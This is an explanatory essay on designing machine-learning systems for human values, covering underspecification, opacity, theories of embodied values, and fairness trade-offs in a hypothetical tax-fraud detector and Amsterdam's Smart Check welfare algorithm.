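# Emergent Behaviour and Opacity in Machine Learning as Obstacles to Designing for Human Values

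## Designing for values when behaviour is learned

Design for values is a family of methods for building technology that respects things there is good reason to care about, such as fairness, privacy or honesty. Its practitioners identify the values at stake in a product, turn each value into requirements, and build to those requirements. The methods were developed for products whose makers decide directly what the product does. The makers of a machine-learning system instead choose the examples and the goal of training, and the system's behaviour results from a long automatic adjustment of numbers. Such a system can acquire traits that nobody intended or foresaw (emergent behaviour), in a form that nobody can easily read (opacity). Designers therefore cannot simply write a value into the system or look inside to see whether it is there.

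### From values to requirements

The best-known method is value sensitive design, which Batya Friedman and colleagues developed from the 1990s onward in research on how people use computers. *Designing Value-Based Platforms* (2026), a paper on software architecture, still ranks it as the most mature way to bring human values into software engineering. The method has also led to an IEEE engineering standard.

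In *Value Sensitive Design and Information Systems*, Friedman, Kahn and Borning describe three kinds of investigation, which designers repeat and combine as the work goes on. In the conceptual investigation, designers ask whom the technology will affect (including people who never use it), which values are at stake, and what exactly each value means. In the empirical investigation, they study those people through interviews, surveys, observation or experiments. In the technical investigation, they examine which values the artefact's mechanisms support or hinder, and what other mechanism would do better.

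An early project on web browsers used all three. The researchers first broke informed consent down into five criteria: disclosure, comprehension, voluntariness, competence and agreement. They then checked Netscape Navigator and Internet Explorer against these criteria and found that in 1999, as in 1995, the browsers accepted every cookie (a small file that a website stores on a visitor's computer) by default without telling the user. So they redesigned the Mozilla browser to show cookies as they arrived. Evaluations during that work led them to add a sixth criterion, minimal distraction, to their definition, because people who face too many requests for consent start to answer by rote.

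Friedman and colleagues define a value as whatever a person or group considers important in life. In *Design for values*, Van de Poel (2024) finds this definition too loose. He points out that some people consider it important to treat other races differently, but this does not make discrimination morally valuable. He uses the word "value" only for what there is reason to value, whether or not people always value it.

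Van de Poel, an ethicist of technology at Delft, also supplied the usual scheme for turning a value into something an engineer can build. Its three levels are the value, the norms that spell out what respecting it means in a given setting, and the design requirements that make each norm concrete. The Delft Design for Values Institute's *From Vague Social / Ethical Values to Concrete Design Requirements* (2018) retells his example of hen housing, where the value is animal welfare and one norm is that a hen should have enough living space. That norm becomes a measurable requirement: at least 450 square centimetres of floor per hen, with a height of 40 centimetres over at least 65% of the area.

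Each step down the hierarchy involves a contestable choice. If the designers of a health app understand privacy as secrecy, they will collect as little data as possible, but if they understand it as control, they need a database of permissions and a screen where users can change them. Designers also have little research to guide these choices. *Designing Value-Based Platforms* cites a systematic review that found only two studies of how to turn abstract values into concrete requirements.

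The process is weakest at the end. Van de Poel suggests testing whether a prototype, when properly used, serves the intended value (or "embodies" it, in his terms), but he concedes that no good methods for validating this exist yet. The gap is tolerable for a henhouse, because a floor that passes inspection will be much the same a few months later. A trained system, however, can pass on one set of cases and behave quite differently on the next.

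### What training settles and what it leaves open

A machine-learning model is a formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters, which start out more or less random. During training, a program feeds in an example, compares the model's output with the right answer, and shifts every number slightly in the direction that would have made the error smaller. After many corrections the errors are small, and the developers check the result on held-out examples, which come from the same source but were kept out of training.

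Language models, the systems behind chatbots, are trained in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. Fine-tuning trains an already trained model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Developers use the term post-training for everything that turns the text predictor into an assistant. This includes fine-tuning on sample conversations, followed by rounds of training in which better answers earn higher rewards.

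No one specifies what the model should do with inputs unlike its training examples. For example, suppose a company trains a spam filter on old mail in which, by an accident of collection, every spam message links to a known scam site and is written in Portuguese, while no legitimate message does either. A rule that flags the link and a rule that flags Portuguese would both make no training errors. Testing on held-out mail from the same collection would not distinguish them, because the two features coincide there too.

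Now the company uses the filter on mail in which the features coincide only 70% of the time. In the other 30% of messages, exactly one feature is present, so one filter flags the message and the other lets it through, even though both had perfect records before. If the link is what actually indicates spam, the filter that learned "flag if B" blocks legitimate mail in Portuguese and delivers scams in English.

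The rule the company gets can depend only on the random starting weights. Suppose the filter computes the score w<sub>A</sub>A + w<sub>B</sub>B, where A and B are 1 if the feature is present and 0 if not, and flags any message that scores above 0.5. Training pushes the score towards 1 for spam and 0 for everything else. Since A and B are always equal in the training mail, only the sum of the two weights affects the score, and any pair that adds up to 1 fits that mail perfectly. Each correction moves both weights by the same amount, so the difference between them never changes. Training therefore takes starting weights of (0.8, −0.2) to (1, 0), which is "flag if A", and starting weights of (−0.2, 0.8) to (0, 1), which is "flag if B".

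In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified when it could return many different models that do equally well on held-out data. They distinguish this from a more familiar fault, in which the training data reward the wrong solution. One skin-cancer classifier, for example, relied on the ink marks that doctors had drawn around suspicious spots, and retraining it on the same data should produce the same fault. When a procedure is underspecified, a good solution is available and scores as well as any other, but nothing in the procedure favours it, so a second run may give a different result.

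Their simplest demonstration uses a textbook epidemic model with two unknowns, the transmission rate β and the average duration of infection D. Early in an outbreak, cases grow at a rate of β − 1/D, so the observed infections determine only that difference, much as the spam data determine only a sum. Two versions of the model can match the early data equally well but predict peaks that differ by orders of magnitude.

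Features A and B have a real counterpart in genetics. Many genetic variants occur together so regularly that a risk score can use one in place of another. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 versions of a risk score for eye pressure, each using a different selection from the clusters of near-interchangeable variants. The versions performed about equally well on British patients, who made up most of the training data, but their performance varied widely on patients from other backgrounds. A version's rank among British patients barely predicted its rank among the others (a correlation of 0.135). An arbitrary technical choice here determines how well a medical tool serves a minority, but nobody making that choice would recognise it as a question of fairness.

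The problem persists with newer methods. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, pretrained 278 small language-model-style networks on statements about the geometry of 5,175 cities. The runs differed only in the random seed, which sets the starting numbers and the order of the examples, and their final errors fell within a 5% band. Yang and Park then fine-tuned each network to work out angles between lines joining cities, using only cases in which all the cities lay in the Americas or all lay elsewhere. The median network scored 0.89 on new cases of that kind, but scores on cases that mixed the two regions ranged from 0.07 to 0.50. Choosing the networks with the lowest pretraining error would hardly have helped. Of the 27 with the lowest error, only 2 were among the 15 that handled the mixed cases well, about as many as a random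 draw would give. The measures that developers routinely watch therefore gave almost no indication of how a network would perform on mixed cases. The networks are tiny and their world is artificial, so the size of the spread may not carry over to commercial models.

Commercial models do show faults of the spam-filter type. Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Chunky Post-Training*, studied Tülu 3, a language model whose developers at the Allen Institute for AI published all their training data. About 11,000 of the training prompts were meant to make the model flatter users less and correct their false assumptions more readily. Some 250 of these asked when a famous person had invented something he had not, such as when James Watt invented the airplane, and the sample answers correctly rejected the premise. The examples were intended to teach honesty, but every question of this form had a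 false premise, and the trained model went on to deny that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. The false denials became rarer when Murray and colleagues retrained models with fewer of these examples, or with added questions whose premise was true, which shows that the data caused the fault.

They also built an automated search for such misfires, ran it on models from the Claude 4.5, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 and Grok 4.1 families, and found cases in all of them. When asked whether 5 + 8 = 13, Claude Haiku 4.5 answered that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5 + 8 = 13. Because the search is designed to find failures, its hit rates don't measure how often ordinary users encounter them. Rephrasing the prompts lowered the failure rate only slightly, so the failures were not merely accidents of wording.

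D'Amour and colleagues recommend an explicit test for every required behaviour that held-out data do not already guarantee, which fits the hierarchy of values, norms and requirements well. The spam filter's designers could require equal rates of wrongly blocked mail in every language. That requirement is concrete and checkable in principle, but their collection contains no legitimate Portuguese messages to check it on, and someone must think to test Portuguese before anyone will look for them.

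### Kinds of opacity

Looking inside a system may not answer the questions that tests leave open. In a 2016 analysis, Jenna Burrell distinguished three reasons why an outsider may be unable to see how a system works. A company or government may keep the system secret, the outsider may lack the skill to read code, or the computation that training produced may not match the way people reason. In the third case, even an expert with access to every file cannot explain in human terms why a particular input led to a particular output. A court order can end secrecy and hiring an expert can make up for a lack of skill, but neither removes the mismatch, which is what distinguishes learned systems from ordinary software.

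Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, build on Burrell by adding a distinction between opacity in practice and opacity in principle. A network may be opaque in practice because it has too many connections for anyone to work through, or because developers replace it every few weeks, before anyone could finish a full review. It is opaque in principle if nobody could identify what its layers mean for the task, however long they had. Wood and Rebera think large trained models are opaque in both ways, but they exempt most systems built from hand-written rules and some small trained models. Their view of large models is a strong claim about what people could ever find out, and research on reading models' internals tests it.

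### Senses of "emergent"

Writers on AI use "emergent" in several senses. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a survey of large general-purpose models, applies it to behaviour that is "implicitly induced rather than explicitly constructed". Taken literally, that covers nearly everything a trained model does, including what its makers wanted, such as filtering spam. The narrower category that matters to a designer is learned behaviour that nobody programmed or foresaw.

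Other authors use "emergence" to mean the appearance of an ability in larger models that is absent in smaller ones, though researchers dispute how suddenly these abilities appear. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, regard both usages as loose. They reserve the word for cases where a new and simpler level of description becomes possible, as when the laws of fluids replace the tracking of single molecules. Surprise or a sudden jump is not enough. The word also describes patterns that arise among many interacting agents, such as the shared naming conventions that groups of chatbots settled on in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024).

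In value sensitive design, "emergent" has its own meaning. Simon, Wong and Rieder (2020) explain in *Algorithmic bias and the Value Sensitive Design approach* that Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum wrote in 1996 of "emergent bias", which appears some time after a design is complete, because society's values have changed or because the actual users differ from the ones the designers had in mind. This bias can appear without any change or learning in the system.

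Emergence and opacity are separate properties. A neural network that reads postcodes on envelopes may for years do exactly what the post office bought it to do, even though it contains far too many numbers for anyone to follow. The two-weight spam filter is easy to understand, since anyone who sees that its weights are (0, 1) can tell that it sorts mail by language, but its behaviour will still surprise a company that looked only at the test score. The epidemic model has just two parameters, each with a plain meaning, and its forecasts can still be very wrong.

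Tülu 3 falls somewhere between. Its network is opaque, but the 250 questions about inventors are in a public file, and a suspicious reader might have guessed what the model would learn from them. Murray and colleagues find this reassuring, since developers can in principle fix a surprising behaviour if its cause can be identified. However, they traced only faults they had already found, in a single model with fully public data.

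Opacity is harmful because it prevents designers from checking a system's weights as well as testing its behaviour. Designers of the small filter could look at its weights before release and find a fault that the test had missed. Designers of a large network cannot do this, and often learn of the fault only when the system does something wrong.

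## An imagined tax-fraud detector and the theory of embodied values

To show how machine learning affects design for values, Umbrello and van de Poel (2021), in *Mapping value sensitive design onto AI for social good principles*, imagine a tax department that trains a neural network to help choose which declarations to scrutinise. (Amsterdam developed a similar algorithm for welfare applications between 2019 and 2023.) The network's input units receive numbers representing facts about a taxpayer, such as the tax owed, the exemptions claimed, any earlier suspicion of fraud, and perhaps age, sex and home address. Weighted connections carry these numbers through a layer of hidden units to one output unit, which indicates whether to scrutinise the declaration.

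### A bias that survives the usual precautions

The department wants the network to be free from bias, meaning that it should not systematically and unfairly disadvantage certain people or groups. Designers who follow the ordinary method turn this value into requirements on the inputs. They first exclude ethnicity, then postcodes, which can reveal a good deal about ethnicity, and any other proxies they can think of.

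The designers then turn to the training examples. A sample that over-represents one group will skew the result, and a network that learns to imitate experienced officials will also learn their prejudices. So the designers correct the sample and either screen the officials' judgments or drop them and train the network on results, rewarding it for picking declarations in which investigators find fraud.

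Umbrello and van de Poel argue that even all this gives no guarantee. The network's choices may fit a biased rule that nobody wrote and nobody can find by inspecting its units. Such a bias would be emergent and opaque. They present this as a possibility but don't show how it could happen, which can be done with a small calculation.

In a hypothetical population of 100,000 taxpayers, 10,000 arrived in the country recently, and the tax form has two innocuous boxes. Half of the newcomers tick both boxes and half tick neither. Everyone else ticks exactly one, half of them the first and half the second. The rate for each box is therefore 50% in both groups, so a designer who checks the inputs one at a time finds no proxy for being a newcomer. But a hidden unit could compute max(0, x<sub>1</sub> + x<sub>2</sub> − 1), where each x is 1 for a ticked box and 0 for an empty one. This unit outputs 1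 only when both boxes are ticked, and only newcomers tick both.

Now let the fraud rate be 4% among people who tick both boxes and 2% among everyone else. If the department can investigate 5,000 declarations, it finds the most fraud by choosing the 5,000 that this unit flags. That selection contains 200 fraud cases, about twice as many as a random one would. But it also means investigating 4,800 honest newcomers, nearly half of all honest newcomers, and no honest people from the rest of the population. With only two boxes, somebody would soon notice this disparity. A real network may combine dozens of inputs in hundreds of hidden units, and the combination that causes the harm may not correspond to anything people have a name for.

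Umbrello and van de Poel suggest training the network for fairness as well as detection, which they think would make a biased outcome much less likely. In the two-box example, the department could require that honest people in both groups face the same risk of investigation, about 5%. It would then check 500 of the declarations with both boxes ticked and 4,500 of the others, and find 110 cases of fraud instead of 200, so someone has to decide whether fairness is worth missing the other 90.

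To measure the risk, the department would also have to know who belongs to which group, although the designers' first step was to remove that information. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the European Union's AI Act, eases this difficulty by letting more developers and users of AI process sensitive personal data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. A fairness goal of this kind still protects only the groups that someone thought to include.

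### Intended, embodied and realized values

Whether such a detector has lost its fairness or never had any depends on what it means for a machine to have a value. Van de Poel proposed an answer in 2020, extending earlier work with the philosopher Peter Kroes. He distinguishes the values that designers intend, the values that an artefact embodies, and the values that people realize by using it. An artefact embodies a value if using it properly serves that value, and does so because its designers made it for that purpose.

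He needs this middle notion because neither the designers' intentions nor the results of use are enough to judge the machine itself. Designers with excellent intentions can make a bad product. Results may reflect misuse or bad luck, so one fatal crash does not show that a self-driving car is unsafe. Results also arrive only after release, and an assessor would like to know earlier.

A sea dike embodies safety, since engineers built it to keep out floods and it does. A bread knife can kill, but nobody designed it for killing, so it does not embody that disvalue. The makers of a badly designed pacemaker meant it to serve the patient's well-being, but it fails to, so it does not embody that value.

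Van de Poel's hardest example is a recommender system that steadily draws users into filter bubbles, although its designers only wanted to serve customers. By his definition, it cannot embody untruth because nobody designed it for untruth. He accepts this result but adds that once a harm occurs systematically, designers can no longer excuse it as unintended. They have a duty to redesign the system, and until they do, it fails to embody the positive values it ought to serve.

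The biased tax network resembles the pacemaker. Its designers intended fairness, but officials who use it as instructed treat newcomers unfairly, so it never embodied fairness. The distinction also helps in choosing a repair. If a well-designed system gives bad results because people misuse it, changing how they use it may be enough, but if the design does not serve the value, only redesign will help. If nobody considered the value at stake, designers must add it to the values they intend.

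Other researchers also use these terms. *Understanding AI Trustworthiness* (2025), a review of papers from two AI ethics conferences, reports a significant gap between the intended, embodied and realized values of AI systems. It gives the example of explanations, which can create an unjustified belief that a system is trustworthy. The review uses "embodied" loosely, to mean how well something fulfils its purpose. It therefore shows that the terms are useful for sorting findings, but it does not test van de Poel's definition.

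### Losing a value, or never having had it

Unlike a dike, some AI systems adapt in use. In van de Poel's terms, a system disembodies a value it once embodied if it adapts in a way that stops it from serving that value under normal circumstances. Suppose the tax network starts out fair and retrains every month on the latest investigations. One month, by chance, investigators find a few extra frauds in one district. The network then selects more declarations from that district, investigators find more fraud because they are checking more declarations, and the next month's data appear to confirm that fraud is more common there. Adaptation can also help a system keep serving a value in conditions where a fixed design would fail.

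Most deployed models, however, do not learn in this way. Their developers fix the weights before release, and the weights stay the same until the next update. A chatbot can still adapt within a conversation, or by keeping notes about a user, but the underlying model does not change. When people discover a fault in such a model, "disembodied" is often the wrong word.

The fault may have been present from the start. The spam filter that flagged Portuguese was already faulty when it was released, although the company only found out later, so it never embodied fairness between languages. In other cases the model stays the same but the world changes. If a new tax rule led thousands of honest families to tick both boxes, a fair detector could become unfair without any change in its weights, much as a dike stops protecting a town when the sea rises. The detector would lose the value without having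 adapted. A developer may also introduce the fault with an update, in which case people have redesigned the system.

That leaves only systems that continue training while in use under the strict definition. The best-known example is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter and shut down within a day, after users taught it to post racist and antisemitic messages. It is doubtful that even Tay lost a value, because van de Poel holds that a system that picks up its values from its surroundings embodies none to begin with.

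### Three causes of unintended consequences

Van de Poel (2023), in *AI, Control and Unintended Consequences*, identifies three broad reasons why technologies have effects that nobody wanted. Designers may have failed to take due care and missed an effect they could have foreseen. They may have been ignorant of something that nobody could reasonably have known. Or the outcome may have been indeterminate, because it depended on later events that the designers did not control.

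A tax department that never checks whether postcodes stand in for ethnicity has been careless. If the bias comes from a combination of inputs that no one had reason to suspect, the cause is ignorance. No amount of study before release could show how tax cheats will fill in their forms once they learn what attracts attention.

Van de Poel thinks design for values amounts to taking more care. It reduces the first cause but not ignorance or indeterminacy, which he thinks matter more in AI than in older technology because an AI system's properties depend on how it evolves as well as on how people designed it. He concludes that designing for values is necessary but will not be enough.

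The argument is sound for systems that keep learning. With fixed weights, much of the indeterminacy disappears, and the rest comes from users and circumstances, as it does with a car or a drug. The argument also depends on a firmer line between carelessness and ignorance than exists. Van de Poel concedes that people may dispute afterwards which of the two was to blame. Obvious tests would have revealed several of the faults described earlier. D'Amour and colleagues, for example, found that their eye-pressure scores disagreed simply by trying them on patients from other backgrounds. What designers can reasonably foresee depends on the tests available to them, so as tests improve, more of what is now attributed to ignorance will count as a lack of care.

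### Design that continues after release

Designers cannot foresee everything, so Umbrello and van de Poel want them to keep designing after release. They describe a four-phase cycle in which designers first analyse the context, including what the people affected care about.

They then identify values from three sources. Some are goals the system should promote, for which Umbrello and van de Poel use the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals. Others are values any AI system should respect: human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability. The rest come from the particular setting.

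In the third phase, designers turn these values into requirements, and the source of a value affects the form its requirement takes. A value to promote becomes a target to meet as far as possible, while a value to respect becomes a limit that no design may cross. Under this scheme, fairness would be a limit for the tax department, and detecting 90 more fraud cases would not justify crossing it.

In the fourth phase, designers build and test prototypes. Umbrello and van de Poel extend this phase over the system's whole life. If monitoring shows that the system has stopped meeting its requirements, or has effects that make new values relevant, the designers repeat the cycle.

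They also recommend incremental deployment, starting with mock-ups and then testing on larger and larger groups, as in drug trials. Their example is Corona Datenspende, an app through which Germany's public health institute began collecting data from volunteers' smartwatches in April 2020. Designers can address privacy before release by using pseudonyms and local storage, but they have to watch people use such an app to learn whether it gives them a false sense of security and leads them to keep less distance from one another. A tax department could likewise start with one office and check whom the network selects before using it nationwide.

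They offer less on opacity. They ask for explanations suited to their recipients, and note that their principles will sometimes rule out a technique altogether. They did not try the cycle on a project of their own, since the tax network is imaginary and they analysed the app only after its release.

European law now requires something similar. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 72*, providers of high-risk AI systems must collect and analyse data on the systems' performance throughout their lifetime, and the European Commission must issue guidance on monitoring plans by 2 September 2027. Under the timetable the European Union adopted in July 2026, the requirements this monitoring is meant to check apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their area of use, and from 2 August 2028 to those covered by product-safety law. High-risk systems meant for public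 authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

Van de Poel adds what he calls meta-values, which govern how a system may change rather than what it decides. His candidates include reversibility, adaptability, transparency and accountability. Transparency here means that people can find out how and why the system changed, not why it flagged a particular taxpayer. He wants designers to build in the meta-values as hard constraints that later learning cannot remove. He leaves fairness off the list because what counts as fair depends on the setting and may change, so designers should be free to revise it.

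Van de Poel suggests making a system reversible by having it store versions of itself so that people can return to an earlier one, a step that the developer of one chatbot has since taken. Going back helps only if the earlier version was better, as it is after a bad update or when learning in use has gone wrong. If the tax network was biased on release, every stored copy is biased too, and if the taxpayers have changed, an older copy will suit them no better than the current one. Going back also does not undo past investigations, but Van de Poel requires only that the system's own evolution be reversible, since he thinks it unrealistic to demand the same of all its consequences.

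Van de Poel also asks engineers to resist their habit of restricting what people can do with a machine. A chainsaw with a lock-out switch, for example, runs only if the user presses the switch and the rear handle together, which makes accidents much less likely. He does not object to this design, but he thinks AI systems should often stay open to human intervention, even if that allows some misuse, because people can correct a system only if they can interfere with it. He does not expect this to prevent all unwanted effects, and he treats releasing AI into society as an experiment whose risks people must accept and limit.

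### Moral reasoning in machines

Some researchers, working on machine ethics, would rather have the machine keep its own development within moral bounds. Van de Poel rejects this programme for two reasons. First, people do not fully understand what makes up their own moral capacities, so he considers artificial ones a long way off. If responsible AI depended on artificial moral capacities, he remarks, there would be good reason for a moratorium. Second, even if engineers succeeded, a machine with moral capacities would not remove ignorance and indeterminacy, and it would make the whole system more complex. The history of technology suggests that complex, tightly coupled systems are more vulnerable to unexpected events.

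The first reason is now weaker in one respect. Language models discuss moral dilemmas at length and apply written principles to new cases, and their developers did not have to settle what human morality rests on before training them. However, a model that argues well about fairness may not act on its own arguments, and its skill in arguing has the same kinds of gaps as any other behaviour learned through training.

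The second reason, which holds however well machines reason, is that a language model reviewing each selected declaration for fairness would assess only one file at a time. In the two-box example, every file would look like a reasonable choice, because the unfairness lies in the makeup of the whole selection. The model might well detect the problem if it were given the totals for each group, but so would an official with a spreadsheet, and using the model would give the tax department a second trained system to check.

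Taken as a general rule, though, the argument from complexity is only an extrapolation from other technologies. An added check can remove more faults than it introduces, and testing can show whether it does. Van de Poel himself conceded in 2020 that a system that can represent values explicitly might be better at upholding them in situations its designers had not considered.

### Objections to embodied values

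The philosopher Michael Klenk agrees that artefacts embody values but objects to making the designers' intentions part of the definition. Nobody can observe a past intention, and a finished product is usually compatible with many different ones. Under such a definition, an exact copy made for different reasons could embody different values from the original, even though no inspection would tell them apart. A product's value also could not change when people put it to a new use, because its design history stays the same.

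Klenk starts instead from affordances, the actions that an object makes possible for certain people in certain conditions. An artefact embodies a positive value if it affords something there is reason to welcome, and a negative value if it affords something there is reason to oppose. An assault rifle embodies a negative value because it makes killing easy, whatever its designer intended. This account suits emergent behaviour well. Van de Poel can say only that the recommender lacks a positive value, while Klenk can say that it embodies a negative one. He can say the same of the tax network, even though everyone involved wanted it to be fair.

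Objects now seem to embody far too many values, since even a spoon can be used to kill. Klenk therefore gives weight to the affordances an object has for normal users in normal circumstances, but doubts that anyone can define "normal" without appealing to practical interests. Tollon (2022), in *Artifacts and affordances*, finds the account insufficient as it stands and proposes asking whether an affordance is meaningful, then grading it by its force.

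Van de Poel can answer part of Klenk's objection. He argues that people who work out a new use for a product and pass it on to others are in effect redesigning it, so its embodied values can change. Design documents also record many intentions. With a trained network, what the designers wanted may be the easiest thing to establish. It is harder to know how the network will act in untested conditions, and Klenk's account does not help with this, because what an artefact affords in those conditions is just as unknown.

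Deborah Johnson and Mario Verdicchio go further and deny that anyone can insert a value into an artefact. They think writers on AI confuse the computational artefact (programs and machines) with the sociotechnical system, which also includes the people who build the artefact, use it and interpret its results. In their view, values are social ideas whose meaning shifts over time, so a string of ones and zeros cannot contain them. Technology and society shape each other, a process known as co-production, and people attribute values to a system because of its effects on things they care about.

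One of Johnson and Verdicchio's examples is an explicitly gender-neutral advertisement for jobs in science and engineering, which a social network showed to fewer women than men. Advertisers of consumer goods value young women as customers and bid more to reach them, so the automated auction made women more expensive to reach. Johnson and Verdicchio conclude that a programmer would not find the bias by searching the code.

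Their other main example is Iron Dome, Israel's anti-missile system. They ask whether the value of protecting Israeli lives has left the software when Hamas finds a tactic that gets rockets through. They find the question absurd, and take this to show that the value was never in the software.

Van de Poel's reply to the Iron Dome example is that a dike that holds back every flood it was built for, and then fails in a higher one, embodied safety all along, and only the realized value has changed. This reply works if it is clear which floods count as normal. Engineers can name a water level for a dike, but someone would have to say which of the cases a trained system may meet are normal. Van de Poel's account therefore depends on the same undefined word as Klenk's, "normal".

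Some of the disagreement comes from the word "value". Johnson and Verdicchio use it in Friedman's broad sense, so they naturally locate values in the people who hold them. On van de Poel's stricter definition, an artefact can serve a value whether or not anyone thinks so. *Can Artificial Intelligence Embody Moral Values?* (2024) supports his view, arguing that values can enter a system through the objectives for which developers optimise it, and backs this with simulations of two methods for building in a moral model. Johnson and Verdicchio could accept that choices about the artefact make a moral difference. For example, the social network could change its code so that job advertisements reach men and women equally. But they argue that changing the code does not by itself determine the outcome.

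Van de Poel largely agrees on that point. His definition already covered whole systems of people, rules and machines, in which some parts may embody a value and others not. In *A sociotechnical system perspective on AI*, Kudina and van de Poel (2024) accept that values arise from people's dealings with technology as well as guiding them. Their example is an algorithm used to detect welfare fraud. Even if it meets a well-chosen measure of fairness, how people are treated also depends on whether officials may depart from its advice, whether the agency cares more about catching fraud or avoiding false accusations, and whether citizens can appeal to someone independent. Designers can work on these things too. The 4,800 honest newcomers in the tax example would suffer far less if scrutiny meant a phone call rather than a frozen refund, and the department could make that change without changing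 the network.

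## Amsterdam's welfare algorithm, 2019 to 2023

In 2019 Amsterdam's welfare department began designing Smart Check, a machine-learning model for choosing which benefit applications its investigators should examine. It is the closest real counterpart to the imagined tax-fraud network, and the evidence about it is unusually good. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency, notes that there are few independent evaluations of AI systems that public bodies have deployed. But Amsterdam gave journalists its code and documents, and ran their tests on personal data that privacy law prevented the city from sharing.

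### The aim and the consultations

A caseworker already read every welfare application and passed suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank records, summon applicants to city hall and visit their homes unannounced. More than half of these investigations found no wrongdoing, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), an account of a joint investigation by the newsroom Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw. The city wanted a model, Smart Check, that would send fewer people to investigators, find problems in a larger share of the people it sent, and treat vulnerable groups fairly. It projected that Smart Check would spare up to 125 residents from debt collection and save €2.4 million a year.

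Officials knew that such projects could go badly wrong. An algorithm had helped the national government wrongly accuse nearly 35,000 parents of childcare-benefit fraud, a scandal that led the cabinet to resign in 2021. Amsterdam had also once used a scorecard that rated applicants partly on their gender, education and neighbourhood.

The developers trained Smart Check on about 3,400 past investigations. The model used 15 features of an applicant, including assets, earlier benefits and the number of addresses on file. The developers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid stand-ins for them such as postcodes.

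The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consultancy Deloitte all approved the project, but the Participation Council, a committee of 15 benefit recipients and advocates, did not. City staff first presented the plan to the council in the autumn of 2021, and in response to its comments they cut the number of features and dropped age. In March 2022 the council wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and should stop. It argued that screening everyone by algorithm was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

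*Guidelines for citizen participation on AI*, the city's own account on openresearch.amsterdam, credits the council with "valuable input" but leaves out its call to stop. Both descriptions are accurate but incomplete. The people the system would affect could change its features but had no power over whether the city built it.

### A model that people can read

Smart Check was an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that gives each feature its own curve and adds up the results. It first computes a sum

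s = β<sub>0</sub> + Σ f<sub>i</sub>(x<sub>i</sub>) + Σ f<sub>ij</sub>(x<sub>i</sub>, x<sub>j</sub>)

where β<sub>0</sub> is a constant, each f<sub>i</sub> is a curve for one feature, and each f<sub>ij</sub> covers a pair of features whose combination matters. For a yes-or-no question, the formula 1/(1 + e<sup>−s</sup>) then turns the sum into a score between 0 and 1. Smart Check flagged applications that scored above 0.56.

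Suppose, using invented numbers, that the constant is −0.2 and an applicant gets +0.3 for an earlier benefit, −0.1 for assets and +0.4 for having had several addresses. The sum is 0.4, which gives a score of 0.60 and a flag. Without the points for addresses, the sum would be 0 and the score 0.50, so a caseworker can tell the applicant exactly what made the difference. The journalists could examine the real model in much the same way, by making up an applicant and checking the score.

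Training finds the curves automatically. *InterpretML* (2019), which introduced this software for building the models, describes a procedure that adjusts one feature's curve very slightly, moves to the next feature, and repeats the cycle many times, so that the order of the features does not matter. Anyone can then plot the result. *Missing Values and Imputation in Healthcare Data* (2023) explains that a curve for one feature is an ordinary graph and a term for two features is a heatmap.

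The city therefore kept opacity low by deciding against a neural network. But a readable rule may still make little sense. *Value-oriented policy distillation for interpretable wind farm power control* (2026), which uses the same kind of model, warns that an expert may find no justification for the model's explanations, and proposes that experts prune it after training.

A readable rule can also be unfair. Between 2012 and 2023, the Dutch student-finance agency used simple, hand-written rules to decide whose grants to check. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) reports that these rules, which were used to assign risk scores to more than 350,000 students, contributed to indirect discrimination. A graph showing that a model adds points for a third address does not show which groups move house most often, so Amsterdam had to compare the model's results across groups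 to find out.

### Four measures of fairness

Amsterdam tested the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. In this "pre-pilot", experts re-examined the applications the model flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives figures for the original model that allow four comparisons between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants. A flag counts as wrong if the application did not warrant investigation.

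| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch | Group worse off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the group that the model flagged | 34.58% | 53.04% | Non-Dutch |
| Wrong flags as a share of all flags (false discovery rate) | 39.60% | 33.33% | Dutch |
| Wrong flags as a share of the whole group (false positive share) | 13.70% | 17.68% | Non-Dutch |
| Wrong flags as a share of people who warranted no investigation (false positive rate) | 25.86% | 43.88% | Non-Dutch |

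The third row follows from the first two. The model flagged 34.58% of Dutch applicants, and 39.60% of those flags were wrong, so it wrongly flagged 13.70% of all Dutch applicants. It flagged 53.04% of non-Dutch applicants, and a third of those flags were wrong, so it wrongly flagged 17.68% of all non-Dutch applicants. On the same data, the model was biased against Dutch applicants by one measure, since those it flagged were more likely to be innocent than flagged non-Dutch applicants, and against non-Dutch applicants by another, since the innocent ones were far more likely to be flagged than innocent Dutch applicants.

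The cause is a difference in base rates, meaning the share of each group whose applications warranted investigation. Dividing the third row by the fourth gives the share that did not, which is 53% of Dutch and 40% of non-Dutch applicants. The base rates are therefore about 47% and 60%. If p is a group's base rate, FDR its false discovery rate, and TPR the share of its problem applications that the model catches, then

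false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × FDR/(1 − FDR) × TPR

This equation comes from Alexandra Chouldechova's 2017 paper on predicting reoffending, which Data Responsibly (2025) includes in a reader on fairness. The first factor is 0.89 for Dutch applicants and 1.48 for non-Dutch applicants. If flags were equally reliable in both groups and the model caught the same share of problem applications in each, innocent non-Dutch applicants would still be 1.67 times as likely as innocent Dutch ones to be flagged, unless the model made no wrong flags at all.

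Under the equation, a city cannot equalise the false positive rate, the false discovery rate and the share of problem applications caught across groups all at once. It could equalise the first two if it let the model catch a much smaller share of the problem applications in one group. Lighthouse Reports therefore overstates the point when it writes that reducing bias by one definition will always increase it by another.

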